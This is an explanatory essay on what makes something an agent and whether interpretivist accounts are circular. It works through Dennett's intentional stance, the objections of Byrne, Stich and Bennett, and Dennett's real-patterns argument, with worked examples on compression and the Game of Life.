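# What makes something an agent, and whether the answer is circular

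## The question, and three ways an account of agency can be circular

In philosophy, an agent is something that does things, rather than something that things merely happen to. A woman who walks down to the beach is an agent, but a pebble that a wave drags up the beach is not. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about what makes something an agent. Some look for the right kind of internal causes, some for a history of natural selection, some for a body that keeps itself going, and some for a mathematical property of the thing's behaviour.

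Another answer starts from how observers predict a thing's behaviour. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can often predict what a thing will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, a strategy he called the intentional stance. He also argued that a thing whose behaviour they can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. Very crudely, then, an agent is anything it is useful to treat as an agent.

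The crude version has an immediate problem, because treating something as an agent seems to require an agent. Whoever does it makes predictions, has a use for them, and takes one view of the thing rather than another, which all sounds like what an agent does. We then need to explain what makes that person an agent. If she is one because somebody else finds it useful to treat her as one, the same question arises about that other person. If she is one for a different reason, such as her brain or her ancestry, it is hard to see why that reason could not also explain what makes the original thing an agent, without mentioning treatment at all.

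Philosophers usually raise this worry against interpretivism, the view that to have a belief or a desire is to be correctly interpreted as having it. Kriegel (2010), in *Interpretation*, offers what he calls a regress-or-circularity argument against it. How serious such an argument is depends on exactly what is circular and on what the account was meant to explain.

### Agents, actions and grounds

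The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. When acid corrodes metal, the acid is the agent and the metal is its patient. Most philosophers mean something much narrower. On the conception that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and an action is an event that is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know was there. On one way of counting, this is a single event that is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar", though alerting the burglar is still something you did.

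"Intentional" also has a technical sense, which is easy to confuse with "on purpose". An intentional state is *about* something, such as a belief that it is raining, a desire for tea, or an intention to leave early. The standard theory of action connects the two senses by holding that an event is an action done on purpose when the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. But some philosophers think that simple organisms act without any states that represent the world. Defining an agent as a thing with beliefs and desires would rule out their view by definition, so it is better to start with the looser definition of an agent as a thing that does things.

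To ask what makes something an agent is to ask what grounds the fact that it is an agent. Philosophers say that one fact grounds another when the second holds because of, or in virtue of, the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* gives the example of a labour strike that exists because truck drivers are refusing to work and are picketing instead. In this case, the strike consists of the drivers' conduct and is not a separate event caused by it. That conduct is not the definition of a strike, however, since other workers can strike, and can do so by following every safety rule so carefully that nothing gets finished.

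*Metaphysical grounding* (Bliss 2020) describes a very common view on which grounding is asymmetric (if A grounds B, B does not ground A), transitive (if A grounds B and B grounds C, A grounds C) and irreflexive (nothing grounds itself), and every chain of grounds ends in something fundamental. This view rules out some answers to the puzzle. If Anna's agency grounds Ben's and Ben's grounds Anna's, then by transitivity Anna's agency grounds itself, which irreflexivity forbids. A few philosophers allow mutual dependence, so an objector who relies on the common view has to defend it.

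### Three circles

An account of agency can be circular in its wording, in what it requires for something to be an agent, or in how anyone could find out whether something is an agent.

A *definitional circle* explains a concept in terms of itself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *when are circular definitions a problem*, a landlord explains that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and a small dog is any dog that isn't big.

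In a *constitutive circle*, whether one thing has a feature depends on whether another thing has it, and so on without end or back to the start. For example, if people can join a club only when existing members elect them, that rule can't explain how the club got its first members.

In an *evidential circle*, people can tell which things have the feature only if they already know which things have it. A shopkeeper is in this position if she can recognise a genuine banknote only by comparing it with another that she knows is genuine.

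An account can have one of these faults without the others. The rule that a tennis ball is out when the umpire judges it to be out is circular as a definition, because "out" appears on both sides. But a spectator can learn what the umpire thinks without first knowing where the ball landed, and the umpire does not need to have the property she is judging. In the club example, "member" has a good definition (perhaps a person entitled to vote at the meetings), but the definition doesn't explain where membership came from. The shopkeeper's note is genuine because the mint printed it, whether or not she can tell that it is.

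The definition "an agent is whatever it is useful to treat as an agent" is open to all three charges of circularity. First, it uses the word it is defining. Second, treating something as an agent seems to require an agent to do the treating. Third, an enquirer may have to know already whether the one doing the treating is an agent in order to find out whether any real treating is going on. Answering one charge can leave the others standing. For example, a philosopher who replaces the word "agent" with terms like prediction and success fixes the wording but hasn't yet explained who is doing the predicting.

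### When a circle or a regress does harm

An infinite regress is a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. Circularity is closely related, because anyone who keeps asking the same question around a circle never reaches an end. *Aspects of the Logic of Infinite Regress Arguments (1995)*, a Toronto dissertation, explains how circular definitions and circular explanations entail infinite regresses. These regresses need not be faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, the same regress can be vicious or harmless depending on what the theory was meant to explain.

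Definitions are the easiest case. If we define *x* as *y* − 1 and *y* as half of *x*, each definition uses the other, but together they fix *x* at −2 and *y* at −1. If we instead define *x* as *y* − 1 and *y* as *x* + 1, the two definitions are equivalent, so *x* could be any number. The landlord's definitions are redundant in the same way, and a tenant would learn just as little if he stated them in one sentence that wasn't circular.

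But an account can fix what a word applies to without helping anyone understand it. Suppose a student doesn't understand how a thing can have a property at all, and her teacher explains that for an apple to be red is for it to be bound to redness. Being bound to redness is one more thing that is true of the apple, so the explanation doesn't help her, and repeating it for this new property won't help either. This is known as Bradley's regress, after F. H. Bradley. It is fatal if the student wanted an analysis, but harmless if she already understood "the apple is red" and only wanted to know what in the world makes it true, because a single state of affairs makes every description in the endless series true.

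Regresses of dependence are harder to dismiss, as the encyclopedia's example shows. Anne has no sugar, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne ends up with a bag of sugar and nobody is missing one, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. In a finite chain of any length, the last lender would be missing a bag, which would explain where Anne's came from.

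Bliss and Graham Priest have replied that such a chain explains more than it seems to. It explains where any particular person got her sugar, since she got it from the next person along. It does not explain why there is any sugar in the chain at all, though perhaps it was never supposed to. The reply is fair, but it helps little here, because the question about agency is what makes *anything* an agent, rather than why Anne in particular is one. A chain in which each agent owes its agency to another agent leaves that unexplained.

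All of this assumes that one thing passes the feature itself to another. Bob Hale called an explanation *transmissive* when the second thing's having the feature helps to explain why the first thing has it, and *non-transmissive* when it does not. Breanna's having sugar is the whole reason that Anne has some, so that explanation is transmissive. But suppose a man has received a letter because a postman brought it. The postman has also received letters from other postmen, but that doesn't help to explain why this letter arrived, so the explanation is non-transmissive. An endless line of postmen would be strange, but it would not be a failure of explanation. So it matters whether an interpreter's *agency* helps to explain why the thing she interprets is an agent, or whether she merely happens to be an agent herself.

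A regress can also fail because it conflicts with the facts, regardless of whether it explains anything. The infinite series of natural numbers is harmless, but an endless series of past events, each caused by an earlier one, is a problem if the universe has a finite past. Similarly, a theory on which every agent needs an earlier agent conflicts with any ordinary picture of the history of life, since there was a time before there were agents.

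Some circular accounts are harmless. We can give the value of a dollar in pounds and of a pound in dollars, and learn something about each currency, but neither has its value *because of* the exchange rate. The two prices describe how the currencies are related without explaining what the value of either depends on. A theory that explains belief with the help of desire, and desire with the help of belief, may likewise only describe how the two are related. Another option is to explain all the members of a group together. Some epistemologists hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well the beliefs fit together, and that each belief is justified because it belongs to the system, not because individual beliefs justify one another in a circle. This account has to describe the system as a whole, but it doesn't require any belief to justify itself.

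Feedback in a mechanism is different again. A heater warms a room, and the temperature of the room switches the heater off. The arrows form a ring on a diagram, but each effect comes later than its cause. The temperature now depends on what the heater was doing a minute ago, which depended on the temperature before that. So describing agents as systems with feedback does not by itself make an account of agency circular.

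Even an evidential circle can be workable. Statistical programs that sort data into clusters need to know where the clusters are to assign points to them, but the clusters' locations depend on which points belong to them. The programs start with a guess, then use the assignments and locations to correct each other until the results stop changing. People might work out which things are agents in much the same way, starting with the clear cases. But a different first guess may lead to a different answer.

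### Actual, possible and ideal observers

When a philosopher says that a fact depends on an observer, it matters whether she means an actual, possible or ideal observer. A singer is famous only if actual people have heard of her. A vase in a locked, empty house is visible because somebody could see it, even though nobody is looking at it. Some philosophers have held that an act is good if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good, even if no such observer has ever existed.

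Theories of mind come in all these versions. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne quotes a late paper in which Davidson requires the observer to be actual. Davidson claims that no one can speak a language unless another creature is interacting with them, a conclusion Byrne finds extraordinary. The puzzle is sharpest when observers must be actual, because each agent then needs another actual agent, which needs one in turn.

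Most interpretivists require only a possible observer, so nobody has to actually be watching. This creates other complications, because an observer can disturb what she observes. Byrne imagines an extraordinarily perceptive believer who is convinced, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching him. If anyone watched, he would notice and change his mind, so no observer could find the belief he now has.

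An ordinary onlooker would miss other beliefs too. Suppose someone out walking alone glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of it and has forgotten it before he gets home. He did believe that there was a rabbit there, and he would have told a hunter if he had met one. So the observer needs to be better than ordinary. Byrne examines the formula that a subject believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to him. The Ideal Interpreter never misapplies the rules that people use to work out each other's beliefs, never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about the physical facts.

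We can idealise the interpreter only so far. If "ideal" just means "certain to be right about what people believe", the formula is true but uninformative, since the number of stars is also whatever an ideal counter of stars would say it is. She has to reach her verdicts from evidence that does not already include them. She also remains, in Byrne's words, "a believer and desirer herself". The formula mentions what she would *judge*, and judging is one of the things it was meant to explain. This circularity remains even though she does not have to exist, and so nobody needs to explain where she came from. Byrne takes it as a reason to deny that interpretivism explains what facts about belief consist in.

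### Six test cases

Any account of agency has to sort some awkward cases, and a handful of them are awkward in usefully different ways.

A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. People say that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees, though anyone who knows how it is wired can predict what it will do without using that word. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is, in outline, hardly more complicated. It in effect compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, keeps going if it has risen, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The bacterium differs from the thermostat in that nobody built it and it dies if it doesn't feed.

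A chess program is much harder to predict from its parts. An opponent would run out of time working through its code, so she asks what a good player would do in its position. In Dennett's well-known example, someone remarks that a program thinks it should get its queen out early. A chess program's purpose, if it has one, came from the people who wrote it.

The example of the remotely controlled human body comes from Christopher Peacocke, and Byrne discusses it. The Body has no brain. A computer on Mars moves it, using an enormous but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and any present stimulus, so its outward behaviour is exactly like a person's. The case separates outward behaviour from whatever produces it. Byrne adds a variant in which Martians control the Body, and an observer who wants to know whether there is a mind behind it must first find out whether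 the Martians have minds. The Martians might themselves be controlled by Venusians, and the Venusians by Plutonians. He also suggests shrinking the computer and putting it inside the Body's skull, to test whether its distance from the Body matters.

Any account of agency has to count people as agents. People also treat other things as agents, so the account has to fit them in both roles.

The last case is a language model that uses tools. A language model is a program that engineers have trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. They can connect it to other software, so that some of what it writes runs a search, changes a file or sends a message, and the result is added to the text it continues from. Like the thermostat, it is part of a feedback loop, and like the chess program, it is easier to predict from its apparent goal than from its parts. It also writes fluently about what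 people believe and want, which makes it a candidate for the interpreter's role.

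## Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett introduced his idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict the computer's next move from what Dennett called the physical stance, the design stance or the intentional stance.

From the *physical stance*, she predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of her keystrokes through all the circuits until the machine printed its reply. In principle this works for any object, but a working computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards machines that have broken down, when one simple fact, such as the machine being unplugged, is enough to predict what it will do. Neither of the other stances can predict a breakdown.

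From the *design stance*, she ignores the computer's materials and predicts what it will do from its program. She needs to know what each part is for, but she can choose whether to divide the machine into transistors and switches or into larger units that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction will be right only if every part does its job. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

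From the *intentional stance*, she asks what the best move would be for a player with the computer's goals and information, and predicts that the computer will make it. She doesn't need to know about the circuits or the program. The computer's goals include winning pieces and giving checkmate, and its information includes where the pieces are and perhaps that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. These predictions can go wrong in more ways than those from the other stances. The computer may break down, or it may run exactly as its programmers intended and still play badly. There may be no single best move, or she may not be a good enough player to find it, as is usual for a human facing a modern chess program. Even then the stance is useful, because most positions offer many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, and she can ignore the rest.

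By 1971, the best chess computers were so complicated that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program. Dennett remarked that an opponent could refuse to take the intentional stance towards such a computer, but would then have to accept losing to it.

### The strategy step by step

To use the intentional strategy, you first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. From these, you predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

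Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and some cheese at the one on its right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, because it can see them. It ought to want to eat and to avoid the cat. So you can predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about its brain or training.

Dennett's method depends mostly on what a system "ought" to believe and desire, and he gives some rules for working this out. The interpreter assumes that the system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Dennett doesn't normally know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, for example, because he doesn't care, although he could easily count them. For desires, the interpreter starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, then adds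 a desire for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these.

The rules allow for false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each needs a special explanation. A man in a bar who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next stool does so because he rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. The strategy also allows for bad reasoning. You start by assuming that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and lower your expectations when it falls short.

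People use this strategy on one another all the time, and it also works on mammals, birds, fish and even clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but you can trick it into taking the second-best. Dennett admits that some of these descriptions are only metaphors. But he thinks it would be hopeless to begin by sorting the things that really have beliefs from the things we merely treat as having them, so he starts from the fact that the strategy works on some things and not on others.

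### What it is to be a believer

*Intentional Systems* defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett was careful not to say that such a thing really has beliefs, and he said it is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

By 1981 Dennett was making a much stronger claim. He held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Believing something in particular, such as that there is milk in the fridge, is nothing more than being a system of this kind whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. One lucky prediction would not meet this standard, but he doesn't say how many correct predictions would.

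Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that observers can detect it only by using the intentional strategy. This puts him between two views that philosophers usually take to be opposed. On one view, having a certain belief is like having a certain virus. It is a fact about what is inside a person, and observers can only make educated guesses about it. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on the interests of the person judging.

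Dennett's comparison with astrology helps show how agency can be defined by reference to an observer and still be a matter of fact. Suppose horoscopes really did predict the lives of certain people, whom we could call "astrological systems". We would identify them by casting horoscopes and checking the predictions, but whether any such people existed would be a matter of fact, and so far as anyone knows there are none. Likewise, whether the intentional stance would work on something doesn't depend on whether you choose to take it. The account needs only a possible observer, because it mentions only what *would* happen if someone took the stance.

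### The lectern and the thermostat

A definition like this risks including everything. While giving the lecture that became *True Believers*, Dennett pointed out that the lectern in front of him might believe it was at the centre of the civilised world and desire above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern did.

His answer is that we learn nothing from this prediction. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. With the mouse, we worked out the beliefs and desires from its surroundings and its needs, before we saw which way it went. (Mathematical tests of agency face the same problem, because there is always some goal that fits a given piece of behaviour.)

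The thermostat is different, because what it does depends on the temperature. Someone who has never looked inside one can use the stance to predict when the boiler will switch off. Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but then decides that this is too generous, because it has no concept of heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it "believes" that something is too high or too low.

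Now suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, until we can hardly interpret its internal states as being about anything except the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett thinks that thermostats and people lie at opposite ends of a single scale, and that there is no single moment at which a system begins to represent the world.

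Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would leave the thermostat off the scale. He proposes a "unity condition", which allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes of behaviour that otherwise have little in common. An animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Like the thermostat, it always has one kind of response to one kind of stimulus, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might respond to many different sights and smells with many different movements. If these episodes share only that the animal does something likely to get it food, we have a good reason to mention food in explaining them.

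Bennett's condition has an advantage over Dennett's answer about the lectern, which depended on what we already knew. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat can predict it without mentioning beliefs, so she gains as little from the intentional stance as we do with the lectern. Dennett's answer would then imply that the thermostat has beliefs for her customers but not for her, which would be odd.

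### The Martian physicists

Dennett considers a version of this problem, which he credits to Robert Nozick, with humans in the thermostat's place. Vastly more intelligent Martians observe Wall Street as clouds of subatomic particles rather than as brokers making bids. They can calculate days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without ever supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If this means that we aren't believers from their point of view, then whether we have beliefs depends on how intelligent our observers are.

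Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have moved his fingers differently, or somebody else could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Dennett thinks a Martian who doesn't realise this has failed to see a real pattern.

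Even if the Martians could correctly calculate what would have happened in each of these other cases, one at a time, they would have no way of saying what the cases have in common, which is that someone orders 500 shares. Dennett later proposed that such a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the whole journey, including how the car slows down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian,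 because the human knows none of these details.

This answer is better than appealing to what we gain from the stance, because it doesn't depend on our limited ability to do physics. It also explains why the lectern isn't an agent. A Martian who never thinks of the lectern as wanting to stay put has missed nothing, since the lectern has no varied behaviour for that desire to unify.

Dennett himself points out a flaw in the contest. A Martian who competes against a human is already treating him as someone who believes his own prediction and wants to win. Dennett suggests that the human could disguise himself as a Martian, but he also thinks the flaw is instructive. If the Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they must view *themselves* as intentional systems. They might fail to notice that we have beliefs, but they couldn't lack the idea of belief. This makes the Martians less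 of a threat to Dennett's view, but it also raises the worry about circularity, because the predictors in his examples are all believers themselves.

### Marionettes and lookup tables

Other objections concern things that are easy to predict from the intentional stance but don't seem to have minds. Peacocke imagines a remotely controlled body that behaves exactly as a person would. By Dennett's criterion, it has as many beliefs as a person. Peacocke, quoted by Byrne, says it has none because it is "just a Martian marionette".

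Dennett seems to have recognized this difficulty. He once conceded that our convictions about who is a believer and a moral agent would be upset if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets under the remote control of Martians. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, replies that on Dennett's account this discovery shouldn't bother us, because the puppets are just as predictable as before. If we would stop counting them as believers, our ordinary idea of a believer must involve more than predictability.

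It matters which feature of the story makes it a counterexample to a purely behavioural criterion. If live Martians control the puppet, they have beliefs and desires, including a desire to make it pass for human. We can also predict a ventriloquist's dummy from the intentional stance, but we take the ventriloquist to be the one talking. So one problem with the criterion is that it doesn't locate the agent. Byrne's version removes this problem by putting the computer inside the skull, and he thinks Peacocke's verdict is then debatable.

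The computer still only looks up its responses in a list. Ned Block described a similar machine that holds conversations. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins the same way as the current conversation and produces the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thought that all the intelligence they showed belonged to the programmers.

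*True Believers* suggests a reply. Dennett argues that his criterion, despite appearances, severely constrains what a believer can be like inside. When engineers make a system slightly more versatile, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. If a speaker had only ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The brain is small and fast, so it can't be consulting a list of them and must represent the world more efficiently. In practice, then, anything that behaves like a person will have a rich inner organisation.

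This is a good reason to treat behaviour as *evidence* of what is going on inside. But Dennett claimed that predictability is all there is to being a believer, which implies that Block's machine would have beliefs if it existed, even though it is impossible to build. He can accept this, or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour, in which case behaviour is no longer enough. Byrne points out that an interpretivist is free to add such a condition. If being a hollow shell counts against having beliefs, we can tell the Ideal Interpreter when somebody is one. So the marionette and the lookup table are objections to judging by behaviour alone, which an interpretivist doesn't have to do.

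### Irrational people

The intentional strategy starts by assuming that people are rational, and Stich objects that they often aren't. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made an arithmetic mistake. A man with a severe chocolate allergy buys a chocolate bar and eats it, knowing that he will have hives for a week. We can easily explain both events by what the men believed and wanted. But an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and wants only what it ought to want. If only ideally rational systems had beliefs and desires, no one who had them could make a mistake in arithmetic.

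In 1971 Dennett had taken a hard line on such cases. When someone does something that seems irrational, we first suppose that he didn't hear or didn't know some relevant fact. If that fails often enough, we give up on the intentional stance and treat him more like a faulty mechanism. Dennett thought there is no coherent way to describe the beliefs of someone who contradicts himself. He also didn't want to relax the theory to allow some error. He compared this to a rule that a game of chess may contain up to *k* illegal moves. Poor players who make three illegal moves per game without noticing are still playing ordinary chess, but badly.

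Stich thinks this misdescribes what we do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy believes quarters are worth 23 cents or is cheating him. Only bizarre mistakes make us doubt that we have understood someone. Suppose Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He remembers the instruction and sees the light, but says that it just never occurred to him to give the order. We would look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

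Dennett sometimes argues that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about which foods are poisonous, but it may well live longer.

Dennett has two better replies. In *True Believers*, he says that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and that this is itself an objective fact about them. That is plausible for self-deception, but not for the boy at the lemonade stand, who clearly believes he has given the right change. In another paper, which Stich quotes, Dennett grants that we also rely on what we have learned about how people typically behave, but insists that we add this to a basic framework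 that assumes rationality. This seems enough to save his main claim, because a person, like a chess computer, can be reliably and voluminously predictable without being perfectly rational.

But Dennett can't do without rationality. As he pointed out in 1971, unless we assume that a creature draws sensible conclusions from its beliefs, we can't use those beliefs to predict what it will do, because any beliefs would be compatible with any behaviour. Attributing beliefs to the creature would then be no more useful than attributing them to the lectern. He therefore needs some standard of what a creature ought to believe. Stich doubts that there is a clear standard that would settle, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there, or whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices.

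Stich argues instead that we measure other people against ourselves. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It's raining" sincerely. This explains why we can make sense of the boy's mistake but not of Otto's. Unlike Dennett, Stich takes these states to be real causes of behaviour, so if the brain turned out to contain no such states, there would be no beliefs. But his account also makes the interpreter's own mind the standard for ascribing beliefs, so an interpreter who reasoned very differently from us might ascribe them to different creatures.

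## Real patterns and what they owe to an observer

On Stich's account, who counts as a believer may vary with the mind of the person asking. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) looks for a position that avoids this without going back to the idea that beliefs are objects hidden in the head.

Dennett starts from things that are neither plainly real nor plainly invented, such as a chair's centre of gravity. It is a mathematical point that nobody could cut out of the chair, but anyone who wants to know whether the chair will tip over needs to know where it is. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics objected for opposite reasons. One thought centres of gravity were only useful fictions, and the other thought they were perfectly real.

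In reply, Dennett describes his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. If we call one of these points real and the other bogus, the difference must lie in what they help us describe. Dennett thinks that beliefs are like centres of gravity, because attributing them lets us predict each other's behaviour so successfully. Those predictions can work only if there is some order in the world, so he asks what makes a pattern real.

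### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black squares with gaps between them. He calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also added noise by switching the colour of some dots at random. The squares in D are almost perfect. In A and C, a quarter of the dots are wrong, but the squares are still visible. F looks like speckle.

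Although the same program made all six frames, Dennett is reluctant to say that bar code is hidden in F, because he thinks an indiscernible pattern is close to a contradiction. He suggests asking instead how much information you would have to send for somebody else to reproduce a frame exactly. You could always send the *bit map*, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For D, the rule for bar code and a list of exceptions (dot 57, dot 88 and so on) would be much shorter. For F, the list of exceptions would be so long that the rule would save nothing.

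Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, in which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. He accordingly counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record of them, "whether or not anyone can concoct" that description.

He doesn't calculate the savings, but we can do so for a made-up case. Suppose each dot has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The best code for the exceptions then needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average, where H is the *binary entropy*:

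H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is the average number of bits per dot needed to record whether the dot breaks the rule. It is small when exceptions are rare and rises to one bit when a dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it. At 1% noise, about nine of the 900 dots are exceptions. Each position takes ten bits to write, so a simple list of the exceptions would take about 90 bits. The best code reduces this to about 73. Suppose stating the rule takes another 50 bits.

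| Dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Bits with the rule | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | −50 |

At 50% noise, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the whole bit map, so stating the rule just adds 50 bits. The rule stops saving bits earlier, at about 36% noise. These figures are only an illustration, and a longer or shorter rule would change the break-even point.

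A general system for sending frames by name could not give every frame a name as short as "F". It would need a different name for each of the 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames, so most of the names would be about as long as the bit map.

It also matters that the copy has to be exact. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if you only want something statistically similar, because you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. By that standard, the speckle in F would have a very short description.

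### Gliders and chess in the Game of Life

The dots in the frames don't do anything, so Dennett turns to a toy world in which patterns move. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells that are each either on or off. At every tick, each cell responds to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off. This is the only law of physics in the Life world, and anyone who applies it carefully can predict the grid's future perfectly.

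The *glider* is a pattern of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. Cells can't move, but it is natural to say that the glider does. If nothing gets in its way, we can predict that after 400 ticks it will be a hundred squares further along, without working out the state of a single cell. Another pattern, the *eater*, destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. Predicting what happens by treating gliders and eaters as parts is an example of Dennett's design stance.

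Mathematicians have proved that parts like these could form a computer that can run any program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a version that could also copy itself would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. From the physical stance, we could predict its next move by applying Conway's rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. From the design stance, we could treat streams of gliders as symbols and work out what the machine will do with them. From the intentional stance, we could work out White's best move and look up which stream of gliders stands for it. This is by far the easiest method, but it is risky, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine mid-game.

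We can see everything in the Life world and we know all its physics, so describing the display as chess doesn't fill a gap in our knowledge of the cells. But someone who never thought of chess would find the display baffling.

If the data are just the moves of the game, we can roughly measure how many bits the intentional stance saves. Dennett says the stance can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. Picking out one of thirty moves takes about 4.9 bits, while picking out one of three takes only 1.6. If the actual move is always among the three, that saves about 130 bits over forty moves. We would also have to state what makes a move good, but only once, however many games we describe.

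If the data are the cells themselves, talking about chess saves us calculation but doesn't shorten the description. The grid's starting state and Conway's rule already determine everything that happens on it, so they are a complete and very compact description of its history. Dennett calls the saving in calculation compression too, but a short description can take an extremely long time to work through. Whether it takes too many steps depends on who has to carry them out, although the number of steps is still a mathematical fact.

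### Two interpretations of Ella

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is much easier to use, so he can make more bets and is getting just as rich.

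Animals face the same choice between accuracy and effort. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater only needs to know roughly where the ants are. This isn't very troubling, because Brown could accept everything in Jones's pattern and just add detail.

In a more troubling case, Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

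According to Dennett, if Brown turns out to be right and Jones wrong, that doesn't show that Brown understood Ella better. Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in what Ella does, and no deeper fact about which pattern gives her real beliefs.

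Dennett accepts that, in the last moments before Ella acted, a close look might have favoured Brown, but says that anyone who had studied her closely enough to see the act coming would have given up the intentional stance for another stance. He also accepts that some interpretations are simply wrong. If Jones has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent a fantasy of hers to explain the mistake, his interpretation has failed.

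The example relies on the stipulation that neither man can ever learn from his mistakes. Dennett's own measure also suggests a way to choose between the two interpretations, which he doesn't use. We could add the length of each interpretation to the length of its list of exceptions and prefer the one with the smaller total. He could reply that the totals might be equal, or that a slightly longer description might be much easier to use.

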